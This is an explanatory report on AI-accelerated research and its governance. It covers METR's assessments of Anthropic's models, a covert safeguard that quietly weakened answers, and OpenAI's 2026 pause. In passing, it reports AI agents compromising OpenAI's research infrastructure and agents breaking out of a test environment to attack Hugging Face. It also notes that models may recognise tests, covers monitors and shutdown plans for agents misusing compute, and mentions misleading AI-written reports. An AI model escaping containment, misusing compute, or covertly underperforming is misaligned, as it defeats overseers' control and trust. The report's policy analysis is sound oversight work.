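Anthropic asked METR to test a version of Mythos 5 before release. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, some centered on R&D, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on what it could do. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR couldn't establish an upper limit and would have needed to develop more hard tasks to do so.

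METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It considered the model's abilities roughly on trend, partly because of a little extra information from Anthropic. It cautioned that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the company.

Anthropic fairly described METR's conclusions as consistent with its own. But METR's main finding concerned full automation, and AI could double the pace of research without automating multi-week projects. A month earlier, METR had raised a similar objection in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, writing that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In June Anthropic did address acceleration separately, but METR's short test could do little to check that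 part of the decision.

### From "well short" to just below two

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

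The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out the most important information. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described the effect of AI as well short of a doubling. The effect may have grown quickly over the summer, Anthropic may have been measuring different things, or one of the two descriptions may have been misleading.

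METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". An early warning should come before the danger, so crossing the threshold would be a reason to prepare rather than proof of an emergency.

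On September 1, Anthropic reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1, the model behind Fable 5.1. It found the model well below its human researchers and its effect on the pace of research "in line with current trends". Anthropic reported that METR's tests were again consistent with this. But METR later estimated that Anthropic's trend had been about twice as steep since October 2025. Being on trend is therefore less reassuring than it was in June, because a model can match the current trend even when progress has already sped up.

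OpenAI's framework raises a different difficulty because it defines High for self-improvement in terms of an assistant for every researcher, without specifying how much help the assistant may need. In February 2026, the company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't reach High. By the end of the summer, OpenAI's researchers were relying heavily on agents, which resembles having such an assistant, but people still often had to step in.

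### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the automated R&D threshold didn't apply. Four days earlier, METR had published an estimate that the company's progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and possibly as much as 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cited that estimate and called Anthropic's decision gaslighting. Mowshowitz accepted the company's decision on biological weapons and tentatively accepted its view that the risk from misalignment was low. Mowshowitz also wrote that decisions about such thresholds are made by collecting data and then going by "vibes", though the results are usually good.

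Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, and METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, but this condition still seems to be met. METR also found no obvious bottleneck, which makes it reasonable to expect more acceleration but doesn't show that more is likely.

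METR's central estimate is that the pace has doubled, but other ways of analyzing the data give much lower figures. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, but it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

On this evidence, Anthropic could defend saying it wasn't clear that it had crossed the line, but it would be much harder to defend ruling that out. A yes-or-no decision doesn't show this uncertainty. A better report would give the probability that the company has crossed the line and explain what it is doing in case it has.

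### Whether the line is vague, self-judged and late

The criticism that these definitions are vague applies most to DeepMind's "substantially faster" and OpenAI's High level. Anthropic's definition includes a number, and revisions have made it more precise. But that precision is of limited use when reasonable ways of measuring the same company's progress give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which index to use, which models to include or how confident the company must be.

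Anthropic answers that AI is changing too quickly to fix the tests in advance, and that developers should instead have to make a strong argument for safety. The history of its automated tests supports this. If a policy had tied the threshold to those tests, Mythos 5 would have counted as able to replace researchers when it plainly wasn't. Anthropic acknowledges that the drawback of this flexibility is that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

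The companies judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve a report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable. Anthropic's own judgment also determines when outside review of a heavily redacted report becomes mandatory, because the requirement takes effect when the company concludes that a model has crossed the automated R&D threshold.

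Anthropic has some checks on its own judgment. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can raise concerns. The trust can demand an outside review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic also gave METR access before any model had officially crossed the line, which is how the public learned that the private estimate was so close to two. Self-judgment with outside access is much better than self-judgment alone, but METR could only publish its disagreement, not change the decision.

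Late detection is the most serious problem, because it would remain even if every company were honest. Anthropic's estimate of Mythos 5's capability has a margin of error of about ±4 points. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, new models would take about three and a half months to get 4 points above the old trend. By then, the company would have made about seven months' worth of progress at the old rate, and it would still have only weak evidence of the speedup.

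OpenAI's Critical level could take effect even later if the company had to rely on the measured pace of progress. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would contain fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate, or about three advances the size of the one from o1 to o3. OpenAI would have to halt development only after those advances had happened. The company could get an earlier warning from its other sign, a superhuman AI researcher, but only if it could recognize such a system promptly.

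Developers can act before they are certain that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Cyberattack abilities are easier to test than AI research abilities, because an attempt to break into a system clearly succeeds or fails. For AI research, the closest equivalent would be to act on forecasts. Anthropic's definition allows this, because it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. METR's assessment included forecasts for a future Anthropic model, so Anthropic can produce the necessary figures. It could publish the probability that its next model will cross the line, and set in advance the probability that would trigger stronger safeguards.

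## Blocking outside users from building frontier models

In the system card it published on June 9, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automated research. In the same document, it announced that Fable 5, the public version of the model, would give outside users less help with building frontier models, and that the company wouldn't tell them when this happened. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up developers who might be less careful. Within two days, after fierce criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible but didn't remove it.

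### The hidden safeguard

The restriction applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind Claude). Anthropic gave three examples: pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares text and feeds it to a new model), distributed training infrastructure (which divides one training run among thousands of chips), and accelerator design (designing the chips).

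*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since removed. Fable 5 would still answer the affected requests, but less well. Anthropic might alter a prompt before the model read it, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it wrote, or adjust a small part of the model through extra training. The user would see an ordinary reply, with no sign that the model could have given a better one. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It didn't specify how much worse the answers would be.

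Anthropic said it worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" that would be as risky as its own but might lack comparable safeguards. It had raised the same concern in its February 2026 risk report, and it said it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But those terms mainly restrain people who intend to follow them, and Anthropic wanted to stop helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

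Anthropic left the restriction on AI development out of the launch announcement and disclosed it only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. The announcement did describe safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. When one of these safeguards catches a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company promised to inform users "whenever this occurs".

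### The reversal

Researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, whose move to OpenAI became public the same month, wrote that this "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist. Neyshabur imagined Claude "becoming a bit dumb" whenever someone working on Alzheimer's needed help with the AI part of the project.

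Late the next day, Anthropic backed down. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would see a notice every time. Software that sends requests to Claude directly would get a refusal with a stated reason, and its developers could choose to have another model answer automatically. Blocked users would still get weaker help than Fable 5 could give, but they would know this and could look elsewhere.

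The change didn't satisfy Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction completely. On the day of the release, Lambert had asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic didn't screen AI research openly, as it did biology. When Anthropic then did so, Lambert credited the company for acting quickly but added that this didn't fully repair the broken trust.

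### The case for hiding it

Anthropic had a practical reason to hide the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard because each refusal gives them some information about what it catches, so Anthropic has to spend time making it robust before release. A hidden safeguard reveals less, so the company could aim it at fewer requests and release the model sooner.

When the requests a safeguard targets are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the requests it flags are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is really about building a frontier model. A classifier (an AI system that screens requests) that caught that request and wrongly flagged only one in every 1,000 of the others would still raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. If Anthropic has to flag more requests to make a visible safeguard harder to evade, most of the additional people affected will be harmless.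 By contrast, if Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% was right, the hidden version wrongly flagged at most three requests in 10,000.

But that percentage leaves out most of the harm. Users couldn't tell whether the safeguard had affected their work, so everyone whose work resembled frontier development had reason to distrust Fable 5's answers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes safety researchers who couldn't work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard and were very hesitant to use the model. A hidden safeguard is also harder to correct. Users have helped Anthropic improve its visible classifiers by complaining about false alarms, but they can't complain about false alarms they can't see. They also wouldn't notice if the company gradually widened the restriction.

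The essay accepts that hiding a safeguard probably makes it harder to defeat, but asks why Anthropic didn't then hide the ones for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous. One likely answer is that hiding them would put honest users at risk. A hospital might ask Claude to look for weaknesses in its software and conclude that there were none, when Claude had quietly stopped looking. This is a good reason not to hide a cybersecurity safeguard, but it also applies to AI development. A researcher who gets a deliberately poor suggestion for speeding up a training run may conclude that the run can't go any faster.

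A hidden safeguard would also have interfered with outside attempts to measure what AI can do in AI research. When Epoch AI asked Fable 5 to invent a better post-training method, the model's method didn't help at all. Under the original policy, nobody outside Anthropic could have been sure whether such a failure was due to the model's limited ability or to the safeguard.

AI safety researchers have long worried about models that appear to help while deliberately holding back. In this case, Anthropic would have caused that behavior on purpose. In the same system card, Anthropic assessed the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. After the reversal, it had to delete a footnote from the card about how the hidden safeguards affected the model's alignment. In Anthropic's defense, it disclosed the policy, although it could probably have kept it secret for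 some time.

Later evidence also weakens the case for hiding the safeguard. By September 2026, AI development was among the categories in which Anthropic's classifiers raised the fewest false alarms, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic gives no figures, and it may have spent the summer narrowing a safeguard that was much too broad in June. Still, it apparently made the restriction both visible and reasonably precise within about three months, so the main benefit of hiding it would have been an earlier release.

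### Howard's alternative

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was restraining the wrong people. In a Twitter thread reproduced by Willison (2026), he said that if a company claims to want a slowdown and has the best model, it should stop using that model for its own frontier research but let everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then stand still "by definition". Howard himself doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather open it up to as many people as possible.

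Howard is right that Anthropic's restriction does not directly slow the frontier, because the leading company sets the pace. It might help indirectly, since a company with a comfortable lead has less reason to hurry. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to delays if it has a clear lead, but only after its models have crossed the threshold for automated research.

Howard's own rule wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing either. Suppose that using the best model doubles a company's pace, and that the leader is six months of ordinary progress ahead of its closest rival. Under the rule, the leader would continue at the ordinary pace while the rival moved twice as fast, so the rival would catch up in six months. In that time, the frontier would advance by six months of ordinary progress, instead of twelve without the rule. After that, the two companies would keep overtaking each other. Each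 would spend about half its time under the restriction, and the frontier would move at one and a half times the ordinary pace. With more companies level at the top, it would move faster still, because only one of them at a time would be restricted.

Howard's rule would therefore slow the frontier, but it would also bring the rival there sooner, with whatever safeguards the rival had. Anthropic said it feared it might help careless developers in this way. Howard's rule should appeal more than Anthropic's to someone worried mainly about speed or concentrated power, but perhaps not to someone worried mainly about careless developers. Another problem is that a company would have to give up its lead voluntarily, and so would the next leader.

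### How much it slows a competitor

Anthropic's restriction may not slow competitors much either. In METR's pilot experiment, people made progress on a small research task 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with the older Opus 4.6, which gives a rough idea of what a blocked developer loses. If the same speedup applied to all of a competitor's research, and labor and compute mattered equally, its software progress would be about a third faster with Fable 5 than without it. If its training compute grew fourfold a year, and its methods would have become three times as efficient each year without Fable 5, access to the model would make its overall progress only about 15% faster.

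The loss is probably smaller than that. Blocked users fell back to Opus 4.8, which is newer than the model in METR's experiment, and the experiment's task suited AI unusually well. The safeguard also covers only part of the work of building a model. OpenAI and Google, the competitors closest to the frontier, can use their own strong models, so the safeguard matters most to developers who have plenty of chips but no comparable model.

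### Safety, national security or business

After the reversal, a spokesperson gave two more reasons for keeping the restriction, one commercial and one about national security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The commercial reason is that Anthropic's terms prohibit using its models to create competing AI systems, which the company described as standard in the industry. The national security reason is that the United States and its allies have better chips than their adversaries, and better software for getting the most out of them. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to erode this advantage, for example by optimizing an adversary's chips. This worry is plausible, since a port of Claude to AMD's chips took only three days.

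These reasons would justify different rules. If the danger were careless developers, a competitor with strong safeguards could qualify for full access. If it were foreign adversaries, American universities could qualify. A purely commercial rule would exclude competitors regardless of their safeguards or location. The actual restriction depends on what a request is about and has no published exemption for careful developers or allied countries, so it looks most like the commercial rule.

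Anthropic's own descriptions add to this impression. *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for software developers, defines the blocked category as help with "competing AI models" and refers to the company's commercial terms without mentioning safety. A heading in the revised system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public just over a week before it released Fable 5, so investors were about to examine how well it could protect its lead.

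But a company that only wanted to hinder competitors could have gone much further. Anthropic's consumer terms, quoted in the LessWrong essay, forbid customers to compete with its services, including by training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The essay calls this clause "absurdly broad", and read literally, it could cover a student who trains a small program to recognize birds. The safeguard enforces only a small part of the clause. A rule based on the content of requests is also easier to operate, because Anthropic can't inspect the safety practices of everyone who uses Claude, and the people it most wants to stop may lie about who they are.

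Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons for this restriction, so the restriction alone can't show which mattered more. A more informative test would be whether the company makes exceptions for people who pose little danger. It already lets organizations that defend computer systems or do biological research apply for more permissive access, but the help pages describing these programs don't list one for AI researchers.

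### Researchers who aren't competitors

Such a program would be useful because frontier development can't be cleanly separated from other research. Some safety researchers train models on carefully chosen text to see whether this makes them behave better, which requires the same kind of pipeline a competitor would build. Others study how models work internally and need code that runs large models efficiently. Anthropic acknowledges that benign machine-learning work can trigger the safeguard.

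One commenter on the LessWrong essay was checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when the conversation switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice. This suggests that a single false alarm often does little harm, at least on tasks the older model can also do. But it also shows how easily a researcher who saw no notice could have mistaken a weakened answer for the best Fable 5 could do.

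Repeated false alarms are a bigger nuisance. After a fallback in one of Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic also charges for requests it blocks in this category, even if Claude hasn't produced any output. It says it does this to discourage large-scale attempts to defeat the safeguards, and because false alarms in this category are rare. A researcher whose work is close to what the safeguards block would still pay for refusals that a biologist in a verified program might avoid.

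The other safeguards probably affected far more people at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a user who asked "What is protein?" and was moved to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. These problems weren't specific to AI development, but they suggest that critics had good reason to doubt that a new classifier would catch only what Anthropic intended.

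### Acting below the threshold

Anthropic justified the original safeguard by citing the ability of recent models "to accelerate their own development". But it may seem odd to restrict Fable 5 for this kind of danger if Mythos 5 wasn't dangerous enough to cross the threshold for automated research.

The two positions are consistent because the threshold concerns how much Claude speeds up Anthropic, which already had excellent models and staff. A developer with weaker models might gain more from Fable 5 than Anthropic did. Anthropic took a similar early precaution in biology. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but was worried enough to block most biology and chemistry requests in Fable 5. Waiting until a model has clearly crossed a threshold would be worse, because evidence of an acceleration is likely to arrive late.

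The more serious complaint is that Anthropic considered the risk of faster AI development great enough to limit its customers, but this didn't trigger any of the obligations that its safety policy places on the company itself. Anthropic could reply that it knows its own safeguards and can monitor its own staff, while it knows little about what customers do with their models. That would justify restricting outsiders more tightly, but it wouldn't explain why faster development inside Anthropic, which is much closer to the frontier, should need no new precaution.

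### Later Claude models and other companies

Anthropic kept the visible restriction for Fable 5.1, released in September, even though it again judged the risk from automated research to be low. It has also applied a similar restriction to one of its cheaper models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model | Restriction on frontier AI development | What happens to a flagged request in Anthropic's apps |
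|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, as released | Hidden | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer without notice |
| Fable 5, revised, and Fable 5.1 | Visible | An Opus model answers, with a notice |
| Opus 5 | None | Opus 5 answers normally |
| Opus 5.5 | Visible | Opus 5 answers, with a notice |

The pattern suggests that Anthropic restricts its strongest models and lets everyone use the ones just below them. The restriction therefore delays the help blocked users can get, because the models they can still use keep improving. In June, requests blocked on Fable 5 were answered by Opus 4.8, while requests blocked on Opus 5.5 are answered by Opus 5, which is better than Opus 4.8.

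Its focus may have changed too. Anthropic's current examples for Fable 5 and 5.1 still include distributed training and chip design, but they no longer include pretraining pipelines and now include writing kernels (low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip) for "certain non-standard chips". These are only examples, so pretraining work may still be covered. But the kernel example fits the argument about adversaries' chips better than the original argument about careless developers.

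It is less clear whether Anthropic kept the restriction on AI development in Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the public model as having "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" but doesn't mention the restriction. This omission is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped it, because the company didn't mention it when it launched Fable 5 either.

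Anthropic said that terms against competing models are standard, but that statement was about contracts, not technical restrictions. Neither the reporters who covered the dispute in June nor the critics they quoted pointed to a comparable restriction at OpenAI or Google. Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's safeguards as a whole were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Another company could still have an undisclosed restriction, and the original version of Anthropic's would have been hard for outsiders to detect. One commenter on LessWrong guessed that Anthropic had disclosed its policy partly to encourage other companies to adopt something similar. If they don't, a developer that Anthropic blocks can use a competitor's model instead.

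### Open-weight models

A developer can also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The company that released it can't screen requests or withdraw access later, so a safeguard like Anthropic's has no effect on it.

How much this weakens Anthropic's restriction depends on how good the open models are at the blocked tasks. An open model doesn't matter if it is worse than the Opus model that would answer anyway. If it is better than Opus but worse than Fable, a blocked developer loses less than Anthropic intended. Once it is as good as Fable, the restriction on that version of Fable achieves nothing, and Anthropic would have to rely on having a better, newer model. General benchmark scores are only a rough guide, because a model could be close to Fable on ordinary programming but much worse at making a large training run work on unfamiliar chips.

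A skilled developer can also train an open model further on its own code and hardware, which might make up for some of the difference. The well-funded developers that Anthropic is most concerned about are the best able to do this. A graduate student who wants help with a training script is more likely to accept whatever the fallback provides.

The safeguard against distillation may therefore be at least as important as the one against AI development. If developers could copy Fable's abilities from its answers and release the result openly, anyone could use those abilities to build AI without Anthropic's permission. Blocking distillation keeps open models further behind, so the restriction on AI development stays useful for longer.

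Restrictions could also make open models stronger by giving people more reason to work on them. Lambert wrote that the original policy had "galvanized" colleagues who build open models, a week after the chipmaker Nvidia had released its open Nemotron 3 Ultra. He argues that researchers need models they can trust, modify and control. A week of anger in June is weak evidence of a lasting shift, and Anthropic removed the most objectionable part of the policy almost immediately. But if a restriction drove many developers to open models, Anthropic could no longer see what they were doing, and its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons wouldn't apply to them.

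Even with a perfect open model for writing training software, a developer can't train a frontier model without an enormous amount of compute. The part of the restriction that concerns chips is therefore the most promising, because better kernels could let a developer with inferior hardware get much more out of it. But open models could undermine this part quickly. Engineers can automatically test whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs, and AI has improved fastest at work that can be checked this way.

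## Limits developers place on their own use of AI in research

Anthropic restricts how its customers use Claude to build frontier models, but their research matters less to the feedback loop than the research inside Anthropic and its closest competitors. A developer that wants to limit its own research can test each model before letting employees use it, reserve certain decisions for people, set compute aside for safety work, or pause training when something goes wrong. OpenAI did most of these things in the summer of 2026, and the figures it published on the effects suggest that its researchers mostly moved their computer chips to other models.

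### A minimum standard

Joshua Clymer, Isabella Duan and eleven co-authors from American, Chinese and other institutions wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. In 2024, an international group of scientists had proposed that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help, but nobody had worked out what would make that approval meaningful.

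The paper recommends safeguards for developers to have in place before AI reaches either of two thresholds. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If agents double the value of each person's work, giving them up would reduce productivity about as much as losing half the staff, so the threshold is an uplift of roughly 2. Anthropic, with an estimated uplift of 2 to 2.5, had probably reached it by the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI may have too.

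The paper recommends that by this point developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested for safety, even if AI does much of the work. They should also be able to detect agents that use large amounts of compute for unauthorized purposes, and have a plan for restricting or shutting down those agents.

AI reaches the second threshold when it can quickly improve enough to be capable of killing tens of millions of people or disrupting key government institutions. "Quickly" means within about a year, with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, developers should be ready to warn their governments of new dangers and to stop well-funded attackers, insiders or the AI itself from stealing their models. The 2026 models that failed at whole research projects probably hadn't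 reached this level. But Clymer and colleagues say most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so waiting for clear evidence would be a mistake.

This is a low standard, as the title suggests. It isn't binding, and the paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Its recommendations don't include pausing or reserving compute for safety. The paper mentions compute limits on experiments, but these are meant to stop agents from misusing chips. A company could follow every recommendation and still automate its research as fast as possible.

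### Testing a model before employees use it

A new model used inside a company may change code or run experiments on a large computing cluster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment tests, which an Astra model must pass before employees may use it. Its use is then restricted for a period before it becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model, limited who could access them, and set up alerts to people who could stop suspicious work. Any project that didn't comply with the new rules had to pause until it did.

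Google DeepMind's framework also provides for safety reviews of large-scale internal use, but only when a model reaches its thresholds for AI research. A company might hesitate to keep a model from its staff for long, because it learns about the model from their use. Anthropic relied mainly on employees' experience with Mythos 5 to judge whether the model could replace them, and OpenAI used what it learned from Astra's internal use to design safeguards for the public version. Letting a small group use the model first is a sensible compromise, because they can discover problems before the whole research staff depends on it.

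Passing the tests is limited evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures doesn't establish that Astra will behave reliably in other settings, partly because the model may recognize that it is being tested. The tests can also come too late, because a model can do harm before any employee starts using it for everyday work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had broken out of a testing environment. OpenAI now also requires stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training.

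### Keeping decisions with people

OpenAI's statement that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system describes its current practice but doesn't commit the company to continuing it. Anthropic also keeps people in charge while giving AI more of the work. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

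Requiring human approval may offer little protection if the person relies on what an AI system reports. For example, a manager who read only the misleading write-ups from Epoch AI's post-training experiment might have approved a large training run based on a score that was high by chance.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* asks developers to understand the evidence themselves, and not to let AI systems assess it unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. Anthropic only partly met this standard when it assessed Mythos 5. People made the final decision, but Claude searched the 886 internal uses for the mistakes that Anthropic cited as evidence.

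OpenAI's goals will make it harder to reserve decisions for people. In September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which works on tasks that people define. Kahn describes the automated researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If so, it would take over some of the decisions about priorities that OpenAI now says people make.

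OpenAI intends the automated researcher to work under human supervision, but that could mean anything from approving every experiment to reading a monthly summary. A more useful commitment would name the decisions that the system may never make by itself, such as starting a large training run, changing a safety test or giving an agent more compute. OpenAI could then check at each stage of automation whether people were still making those decisions with enough information. It has set public deadlines for its goals but hasn't published a comparable schedule for the safeguards that an automated researcher would need.

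### Reserving compute for safety work

A company can also promise part of its compute to safety research, so that safety researchers don't have to compete with product teams for it. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

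OpenAI's September 2026 account emphasizes safety work but doesn't commit a share of compute to it. Such a commitment would matter more now than in 2023, because a safety team that can run thousands of automated researchers has little use for them without enough compute to test their ideas. The commitment would also need to define safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so without a definition, a company could meet its quota by relabeling work it would have done anyway.

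### OpenAI's summer restrictions

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated software environments for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. Reinforcement learning slowed sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

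The pause didn't stop all research. OpenAI let some work resume under stronger controls and kept other work paused. Astra models continued to use compute for reinforcement learning, but most of it between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments because it might be able to carry out cyberattacks. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

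OpenAI published these percentages without the underlying amounts, but the percentages are enough to work out the proportions. A 17.2% rise can offset 85% of a 59.2% fall only if the other models were already using almost three times as much compute as Astra. If the total before the new rules is set at 100, the allocations were approximately:

| Models | Before the August 7 rules | The following week |
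|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra's share of compute fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, but total compute fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models, which matches what the researchers told the company.

One week of data isn't enough to establish how much of the change the new rules caused. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown, so work on other models might have increased anyway. Some of the drop in Astra's allocation may have come from safety tests ending. The figures also cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analyzed, not pre-training or the compute that runs coding agents. Still, OpenAI has no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily its researchers worked around a restriction, and its explanation is plausible, since chips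 are expensive and researchers usually have more ideas than they can test.

### Pausing a model without pausing the compute

Moving Astra to a more secure environment was useful even though the chips stayed in use. The immediate worry was that Astra could break into computer systems, and an older model with weaker abilities is less dangerous in that respect. Addressing that worry did not require OpenAI to do less research.

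A restriction on one model slows the feedback loop much less. Researchers can develop a better training method or a new set of exercises on an older model and apply it to Astra once the restriction ends. They can also keep using older models as coding agents. Agent use grew, and the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. This makes a large slowdown in research progress unlikely, though it doesn't prove that progress was unaffected.

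To slow its research, a company would have to limit the total compute available for it. At OpenAI, the fall in Astra's allocation freed about 15% of the compute in the analyzed workloads, and other models took up nearly 13 of those 15 percentage points. The company could instead have left those chips idle, lent them to safety researchers or used them to serve customers.

Each option for the freed compute has a drawback. Idle chips cost money and produce nothing. Safety research is the most attractive use, but some of it also improves capabilities, and a safety team may not be ready to use a sudden supply of chips. Serving customers earns money that can buy more chips for research later. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should consider what happens to compute under new controls, but it doesn't propose a rule. A developer could decide before a pause where the freed compute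 would go, and publish the total used for research before, during and after the pause.

### Deciding when to stop and restart

OpenAI's summer restrictions matched some of the recommendations in *Bare Minimum Mitigations*. The company limited what its agents could do, shut down a service they depended on and arranged for people to stop suspicious work. But the paper recommends having such protections in place before agents do most of the research, and OpenAI strengthened its protections only after agents had compromised its infrastructure. The paper had warned in April 2025, 15 months before the July shutdown, that agents might compromise development servers.

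OpenAI has promised to respond to unacceptable risks, including by slowing or stopping development or deployment of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and it acted on that promise in July. But the company decides which risks are unacceptable, and in its account of that response, it doesn't name a test that its systems had to pass before training resumed. It would be better to specify in advance which events require a pause, how much work must stop and who may restart it. Otherwise, the people who decide whether the danger has passed may also be under pressure to release the next model.

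Astra's release shows that a company can reach its highest danger level without stopping for long. OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model with Critical cyberattack abilities and released it on September 3, 27 days after the August restrictions began. It argued that its added safeguards were strong enough and that Astra was better aligned than the previous model. The release is consistent with a framework that requires protections but not a permanent halt.

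The same approach would be less reassuring if a model reached the Critical level for self-improvement. Better security could stop attackers from stealing the model, and monitoring might catch it doing something unauthorized, but neither would give people more time to understand its research or prepare for the next model. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the time people had would depend largely on whether "adequate" included a limit on speed.

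### Whether one company can hold back alone

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can pause some of its training for two weeks and still release a frontier model soon afterwards. A longer pause would be much harder. If a competitor's models improve by 14 to 28 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they would gain about 0.5 to 1 point in two weeks, which is too little to measure reliably, and 3.5 to 7 points in three months. Mythos 5 scored only 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, so a company that made no progress for three months could fall behind by more than one model release.

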